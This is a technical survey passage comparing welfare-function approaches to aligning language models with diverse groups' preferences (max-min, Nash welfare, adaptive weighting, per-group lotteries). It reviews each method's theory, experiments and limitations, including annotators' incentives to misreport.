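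### Reaching the objective through weighted sums

*Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) handles any welfare function in the isoelastic family by maximizing a series of weighted sums. The developer sets a target level of welfare, $c$, and the target set contains every list of group values that reaches it. In each round, the algorithm finds the point in this set nearest to the current values and uses the direction towards it as the new weights.

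For max-min, the target set contains every list in which all values are at least $c$. If $c = 5$ and the current values are (4, 3), the nearest point in the set is (5, 5). The shortfalls are 1 and 2, so the weights are 1/3 and 2/3, whereas MaxMin-RLHF would update only for group 2. The developer has to guess $c$. With two groups, an error in that guess leaves the lowest value below the best possible minimum by at most about 2.4 times the error.

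Xiong and Singh tested the method on Llama2-7B, using rewards for qualities such as harmlessness and helpfulness in place of groups. With those two weighted equally, their policy ended 0.015 from the target, compared with 0.078 for the best alternative. With harmlessness and humour, the distances were nearly equal, at 0.720 and 0.723. They used an exponent of 0.5, between the sum and Nash welfare, so these results don't directly test max-min or Nash.

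Weighted sums are cheap if the developer has already trained a policy for each group. Since a reward enters its best policy as an exponential factor, combining the group policies $\pi_k$ as

$$\pi(y) \propto \prod_k \pi_k(y)^{\lambda_k}$$

gives the best policy for the weighted sum of their rewards, with no further reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues' method, MPO, uses this formula and searches only for the weights.

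MPO also changes what max-min means. Before comparing groups, it subtracts from each group's reward the best penalised score that the group could have had on that prompt. Its target is therefore the policy that minimises the largest alignment gap, which may not be the policy with the highest minimum value. The subtraction removes the arbitrary zero point of each group's rewards, but a group with larger fitted rewards can still have more influence.

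Wang and colleagues compared MPO with MaxMin-RLHF on Qwen 2.5-7B, again using qualities (helpfulness, harmlessness and humor) rather than groups. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged the responses against those of the reference policy. With a strong KL penalty, MPO's lowest win rate across the three qualities was 53.1%, and MaxMin-RLHF's was 46.1%. With a weak penalty, the figures were 46.3% and 44.6%, so both methods lost to the reference policy on their worst quality. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the MaxMin-RLHF policy learned from existing reward models while MPO's policies learned directly from preference data.

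MPO saves training time but needs several models in memory. Sampling exactly from the combined policy is also difficult, because normalizing its probabilities requires a sum over all possible responses. Mixing the models' probabilities one word at a time only approximates that policy.

### Maximising the product when rewards are uncertain

Zhong and colleagues' algorithm for Nash welfare addresses a different problem, that each group may have supplied too few choices to estimate its reward well. They describe each response by $d$ numerical features and assume that a group's reward is a weighted sum of these features plus the constant $C_0$. They also assume that every group's weights are a combination of the same $r$ patterns, where $r$ is much smaller than $d$. With 24 groups, 24 features and 3 patterns, fitting each group separately would mean estimating 576 weights. Fitting them jointly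 requires 144 numbers, 72 for the shared patterns and 72 for how the groups combine them.

The algorithm then draws a confidence set around each group's estimate, containing every reward plausible given the data. It scores a policy by the lowest product of group values that these sets allow, and returns the policy with the highest score. This pessimism stops the algorithm from choosing a response that looks excellent only because annotators rarely compared it with anything.

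With probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen policy's Nash welfare falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times

$$C^* \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(r^2 + \frac{d\,r^2 \log d}{M} + \log\frac{M}{\delta}\right)}.$$

- $n$ is the number of comparisons from each group. Four times as many would halve the bound.
- $r^2$ is the cost of learning how each group combines the patterns.
- $d\,r^2\log d / M$ is the cost of learning the patterns themselves, which the $M$ groups share.
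- $\log(M/\delta)$ is the cost of a guarantee that covers every group at once.
- $C^*$ is large when the data says little about the responses that the best policy would give.

The same rate holds for the sum and for max-min, so this theory gives no statistical reason to prefer one welfare function over another.

Zhong and colleagues tested the algorithm in a simulation with 24 parties, three prompts and nine possible responses. The program tried all 729 ways of assigning one response to each prompt. The parties formed three clusters, each with a favourite response, and another response was a compromise. At every sample size, the algorithm came closer to the best Nash welfare than separate fits or pooled rewards did. Pooling still fell substantially short with more data, and giving each party equal weight in the pool did not close the gap.

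The experiment used simulated features, rewards and choices, not a language model. Nobody could list every policy available to a language model. Zhong and colleagues suggest a gradient method for larger problems but leave scaling it up to future work.

### The minimum of averages and the average of minimums

In that simulation, the policy with the highest Nash welfare gives each cluster its favourite response on one of the three prompts and never uses the compromise. Before adding $C_0$, the clusters' average rewards under this policy are about 0.83, 0.75 and 0.58, compared with 0.75, 0.75 and 0.50 under a policy that always gives the compromise. No cluster does worse on average, but on every prompt two clusters get a response they dislike.

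Whether this is acceptable depends on when the developer averages. MaxMin-RLHF averages each group's reward over all prompts and then takes the minimum. One rule in Srewa and colleagues takes the minimum across groups for each question, so training raises the average of these minimums. Suppose policy X gives two groups rewards of (1, 0) on one prompt and (0, 1) on another, while policy Y gives (0.3, 0.3) on both. If the prompts count equally, X scores higher under MaxMin-RLHF (0.5 against 0.3), and Y scores higher under the per-question rule (0.3 against 0).

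| Policy | Minimum of averages | Average of minimums |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 0 |
| Y | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The first rule picks X and the second picks Y. X seems better if the same people ask both kinds of question, since the good answers they get can make up for the bad ones. If each person asks only one kind, good answers to some people don't make up for bad answers to others.

Taking the minimum for each response produces an ordinary reward that standard RLHF software can use. But it makes the zero problem worse. Annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, so their choices leave a free constant for each group on every prompt. Averaging before taking the minimum reduces these to one constant per group. Srewa and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring how closely the model's answer matches each group's predicted survey answers, on a scale with a fixed zero.

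### Annotators who misreport

All these methods assume that annotators choose honestly, but under max-min an annotator may get a better result by exaggerating. In the earlier example of policies A, B and C, worth (10, 1), (6, 3) and (4, 4), suppose that group 1 is a single person. If everyone chooses honestly, max-min selects C. Group 1's honest choices would favor B's responses over C's 88% of the time, but this person could choose B's 98% of the time instead. If the developer's choice of zero for the reward scale keeps B at 6, C then appears to be worth only 2 to group 1. Max-min switches to B, and the person gets 6 instead of 4. One person's exaggeration would have little effect in a large group, so this problem, too, mainly affects small groups.

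Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that neither MaxMin-RLHF nor Zhong and colleagues' method is strategyproof, meaning that annotators can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. For Zhong and colleagues' method, they construct a case in which one annotator brings average welfare close to zero by feigning a strong preference about a feature that nobody cares about, even though a nearly ideal policy exists.

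Preventing such manipulation completely can greatly reduce average welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that with $k$ annotators, any strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average welfare in the worst case, however much data it has. The proof relies on a theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, which implies that a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter's preferences or choose between two fixed options. The $1/k$ bound is on average welfare, so it doesn't measure the worst-off annotator's loss.

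As a partial remedy, they estimate each annotator's reward separately and take the median weight on each feature, again allowing for uncertainty. Exaggerating an already extreme preference doesn't move a median, and they prove that the gain from misreporting shrinks as each annotator supplies more data. The proof requires that a policy can adjust every feature independently, which seems unrealistic for text, where longer answers are usually more detailed. The median also protects minorities poorly. If four fifths of annotators put the same weight on a feature, that weight is the median, whatever the remaining fifth want.

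## Checking what the worst-off group gains and what others lose

### Pareto efficiency

After training, a developer can estimate what each group gets from the new policy and compare it with the alternatives. The least controversial test is Pareto efficiency, which requires that no available policy be better for one group and worse for none. Plain max-min can fail this test because it treats policies that give two groups (4, 4) and (5, 4) as tied and may return the first. It guarantees only the weaker condition that no other policy is better for every group. Leximin avoids this problem, as would maximizing the minimum plus a small multiple of the average.

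Ties like this are most likely when the worst-off group is indifferent between several responses, because max-min then scores those responses equally even if other groups prefer one of them. A KL penalty breaks the tie in favour of the policy closer to the reference policy, even if that policy is worse for group 1.

An exact maximiser of Nash welfare is always efficient, because raising one positive value without lowering another raises the product. With limited data, though, a developer can only get close to the maximum. Zhong and colleagues call a policy $\tau$-approximately Pareto efficient if no other policy gives every group at least as much and some group at least $1+\tau$ times as much. Their Theorem 3.7 shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, their algorithm's policy meets this condition for some $\tau$ no larger than a constant times

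$$C^* M \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(r^2 + \frac{d\,r^2 \log d}{M} + \log\frac{M}{\delta}\right)}.$$

This is $M$ times their bound on the loss of Nash welfare, where $M$ is the number of groups. The extra factor appears because Nash welfare is an $M$-th root, so a large gain for one group among many changes it only slightly. With 24 groups, if a policy's Nash welfare is 1% below the best, it could still be possible to raise one group's value by 27%.

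The values in the theorem also include the constant $C_0$, which makes percentage gains look smaller. If $C_0$ is 10, a rise from 11 to 12 is only 9%, but without the constant the group's value doubles from 1 to 2. Like the rest of this theory, the theorem doesn't cover policies that randomise. It applies to Nash welfare, not to max-min.

In practice, a developer can only compare the policies they have trained. If the pooled policy is better for every group than the max-min policy, training has probably gone wrong.

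### What a majority would choose

Neither Pareto efficiency nor max-min limits how much the majority should give up. Max-min ranks (4.1, 4.1) above (100, 4), whatever the sizes of the two groups. In the earlier three-policy example, where A, B and C are worth (10, 1), (6, 3) and (4, 4) to groups 1 and 2, moving from A to C lowers group 1 from 10 to 4 and raises group 2 from 1 to 4. If group 1 makes up 80% of users, the move leaves 80% of users worse off.

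A developer could account for group size by raising each group's value to the power of its population share before multiplying. With shares of 80% and 20%, A scores 6.3, B 5.2 and C 4, so A, the majority's favourite, has the highest Nash welfare. B wins only when group 1's share is between about 42% and 68%.

But without the weights, the result depends on how the developer draws the groups. Splitting group 2 into two identical halves changes the products to 10, 54 and 64, and the choice moves from B to C. Weighting groups by size prevents this. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their equal weights are a normative choice.

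*Pairwise majority consistency* is a stricter standard that requires a rule to return the ranking that agrees with a majority on every pair of responses, if one exists. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority agrees with the order A, B, C on every pair, so a consistent rule puts A first. Pooled training puts B first because it orders responses by Borda count, and B wins 70% of its comparisons on average while A wins 60%. If each group values its first, second and third choices at 2, 1 and 0, B is also the best single response under both max-min and Nash welfare.

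When there are only two groups and the members of each agree with one another, majority consistency requires the final ranking to match the larger group's entirely, so anyone who wants to protect the minority has to reject it.

Majorities can also form a cycle. Suppose three equal groups rank three responses A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. Then two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so no ranking agrees with all three majorities. A *von Neumann winner* is a lottery over responses that wins at least half the time against any other lottery, and here it picks each response a third of the time. Zhong and colleagues provide a second algorithm that finds an approximate von Neumann winner from limited data, without assuming that people's choices come from a reward.

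The von Neumann winner does little for minorities. In the 60/40 example, it is always A. Zhong and colleagues also show that it matches the utilitarian solution for two equally weighted groups whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

"Nash learning from human feedback", by Munos and colleagues, treats training as a game between two policies, in which each scores when people prefer its response to the other's. "Nash" refers to the equilibrium of this game, which is a von Neumann winner. The method's results resemble majority rule more than Nash welfare, because it does not use groups or multiply their values.

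### The MaxMin-RLHF experiments

Chakraborty and colleagues published the first substantial tests of max-min training for language models in 2024. In their GPT-2 experiment on film reviews, the pooled policy didn't satisfy the minority's preference for brevity, but the max-min policy produced reviews that were both positive and short. Because these two aims are compatible, the experiment doesn't show what max-min does when one group has to lose.

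The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B and three pairs of groups with opposed instructions, P1 to P3. P1 pairs the elementary-school and PhD groups from the earlier accuracy test. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each policy won against the original Tulu2-7B.

| Training | P1A | P1B | P2A | P2B | P3A | P3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
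| Pooled, 1:1 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
| Pooled, 10:1 | 55.1 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 |

Compared with pooled training at 10:1, max-min raised the lower win rate in each pair by 8 to 13 points. But the max-min policy appears to have learned from evenly split groups, so the 1:1 row is a fairer comparison. In that row, max-min raised the lower win rate by 5.5, 0.8 and 2.9 points. The majority seems to have lost very little, since its win rate under max-min was only about one point below its best under pooled training at any ratio.

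These differences are small for a test with 50 prompts, where a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about seven points. GPT-4 also served as both the annotators and the judge, so the results show how well the policies satisfied GPT-4's simulation of each group. Both groups in a pair preferred the new policy to the original even though their instructions were opposed, so some of the gain probably came from better writing in general.

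The biggest gap is the lack of a baseline that maximises the sum of separately learned group rewards. MaxMin-RLHF both learns a reward for each group and maximises the lowest value, so comparing it only with pooled training doesn't show which change helped.

### A comparison with human raters

In an earlier study, *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) varied the welfare function while keeping the rewards fixed. They asked small groups of people in the United Kingdom to write their opinions on political questions. A version of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, then wrote 16 candidate consensus statements for each group. A reward model predicted how much each participant would agree with each statement, and the researchers used these predictions to select one statement under each of three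 welfare functions, the sum, Nash welfare and max-min. The participants then rated the selected statements.

If the choice of welfare function mattered, the max-min selection should have had the highest minimum rating and the utilitarian selection the highest average. Neither did, and the Nash selection did not score highest on Nash welfare either. Contrary to this prediction, the utilitarian selection had a higher minimum than the max-min selection, and this was the only statistically significant difference.

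Bakker and colleagues suggest that the three rules mostly favoured similar statements because the utilitarian rule already helped the strongest dissenters. In 41% of the rounds that began with a divided group, everyone agreed with a statement chosen by the utilitarian rule. This may have left little conflict for max-min to resolve.

Prediction error probably hurt max-min too, because max-min relies on the lowest prediction, which is noisier than the average. If a reward model makes independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 for five people who agree equally, the error in the average prediction has a standard deviation of about 0.45. The error in the lowest prediction has a standard deviation of about 0.67, and that prediction is also too low by 1.2 on average.

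The test also had limited power to distinguish between the rules, because selecting from 16 finished statements changes a model's output much less than reinforcement learning can. The welfare function might therefore matter more in training.

### Average, minimum and adaptive weights

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki ran two studies that scored models against the predicted survey answers of countries or demographic groups. They compared training on the average score, training on the lowest score, and an adaptive scheme of their own.

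The adaptive scheme keeps a running average of each group's past scores and gives more weight to groups with lower averages. A group whose running average is 0.1 lower than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight. Every group keeps some weight, and the scheme returns to a plain average once the groups' scores are nearly equal.

In the December 2025 study, Srewa and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model on Pew's Global Attitudes surveys, with mixed results. When the model ranked the possible answers, and both training and testing used a Borda score, the worst-off country scored 0.47 after training on the average, 0.45 after adaptive training and 0.44 after training on the minimum. The paper's text gives 0.61 as the worst-country score after adaptive training, but its table lists 0.61 as the average across countries.

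Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, repeated the comparison in April with three models and a second survey dataset, and the adaptive scheme did better. The table shows their results for ranking answers to the global surveys. Each cell gives the worst-off country's score, then the mean across countries.

| Model | Original model | Average | Minimum | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.434 / 0.461 | 0.359 / 0.469 | 0.420 / 0.475 | 0.461 / 0.511 |
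| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.351 / 0.363 | 0.417 / 0.526 | 0.431 / 0.451 | 0.487 / 0.536 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.277 / 0.326 | 0.353 / 0.416 | 0.409 / 0.422 | 0.429 / 0.442 |

Training on the minimum helped the worst-off country more than training on the average did, but it could lower the mean by more than the worst-off country gained. With Llama, it raised the worst-off country's score by 0.014 and lowered the mean by 0.075. Adaptive training scored higher than training on the minimum on both measures for all three models. With Gemma, training on the minimum left the worst-off country with a lower score than it had under the original model.

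Srewa and colleagues report that adaptive training raised the worst-off group's score by up to 28% over averaging. This matches Gemma's scores in the table, which are 0.359 with averaging and 0.461 with adaptive training. But averaging had lowered Gemma's score, so the gain over the original model is only 6%.

The advantage was smaller on OpinionQA, a survey dataset of American demographic groups. When the models ranked answers, the worst-off group did slightly better under training on the minimum than under adaptive training, both with Llama (0.294 against 0.285) and with Qwen (0.237 against 0.230).

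Surprisingly, maximising the minimum often produces a lower minimum. Srewa and colleagues argue that this happens because each update uses only the lowest score and discards the information in the other groups' scores, so learning can stall once the worst-off group improves.

A mismatch between training and testing probably also matters. Training took the lowest group score on each question, while the test averaged each group's scores over all questions and then took the lowest. These objectives can favour different policies, as the earlier example of policies X and Y showed. Adaptive weights depend on each group's running average, which is much closer to what the test measured. The result is therefore weak evidence against MaxMin-RLHF, which also averages before taking the minimum.

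The ranking score can make the problem worse because it gives credit only for options that the model puts in exactly the same position as the country does. Suppose four countries rank four options ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. Every possible ranking then gives at least one country a score of zero, so the minimum is always zero and the model learns nothing about preferences from the question. Unequal weights would still favour the country that was behind.

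Both studies scored the models against another model's predictions of each group's answers, and those predictions had also supplied the training rewards. Both studies used multiple-choice questions, so their results provide little evidence about open-ended conversation, where groups might disagree about tone, length or what to leave out.

None of these experiments involved a deployed product, and none of the papers documents a deployed model trained on a max-min or Nash objective.

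### Giving groups different responses

A developer can avoid some of these trade-offs by giving different users different answers. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) assume that a chatbot knows which groups a user belongs to, perhaps from account settings or past conversations. Their algorithm learns a lottery over responses for each group and mixes the lotteries for users who belong to several groups. It needs only one comparison from each person in the training data.

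Brodkey and colleagues measure success by *distortion*, which is the welfare a group would get from its own best single lottery divided by the welfare it actually gets. A distortion of 1 means the group gets all of that welfare, and 1.25 means it gets 80%. They tested the algorithm on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, and on synthetic ratings that Claude Haiku 4.5 produced, while playing 16 personas, for six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The table gives the average distortion for the worst-off group.

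| Method | Coffee | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Different lotteries for different groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Same algorithm, one lottery for everyone | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Uniformly random choice | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee study, both methods that learned one lottery for everyone did worse for the worst-off group than serving coffee at random. They raised welfare across the whole population but lowered it for several subgroups. Random choice did much worse with the written answers, partly because two of the six were factually wrong and few raters liked them.

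Brodkey and colleagues didn't include a max-min policy, so we can't tell from the study how much of the gain a single, fairer lottery could have achieved. They also chose among a few fixed options rather than training a language model. Still, if people differ only in taste, giving them different answers looks better than a compromise that neither group much likes. This helps less when the developer doesn't know a user's group, or when members of the same group disagree.

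### Deciding whose labels to buy

In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) apply a welfare function before training begins. They consider a developer who uses an AI model to predict most people's preferences and can afford human labels for only some comparisons. The predictions are better for some people than for others, so splitting the labeling budget evenly could leave some people's preferences badly represented.

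They give each person a score of 1 minus the average squared error of their labels, counting human labels as having zero error. They combine the scores with an isoelastic welfare function and repeatedly buy the label they estimate will increase welfare the most. In one setting, the function adds 0.5 to each score and uses an exponent of −5. The same improvement in accuracy then counts about 4.3 times as much for someone with a score of 0.6 as for someone with 0.9. The developer can also give extra weight to a chosen group.

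This use of a welfare function avoids much of the trouble with fitted rewards, because squared error has the same zero and scale for everyone. But this error measures how well the developer knows people's preferences, and a model could predict someone's preferences perfectly and still give them an answer they dislike.

Ding and colleagues compared policies trained entirely on AI-generated labels with policies trained entirely on true labels. Adding 20% of the true labels, with extra weight on a chosen group and on people with low scores, closed 75–86% of the gap in how well the policies predicted preferences. These training experiments used synthetic personas, so even the true labels were synthetic. Better labels for poorly understood groups could be especially useful in max-min training, where a badly estimated reward for one small group can determine the whole policy.
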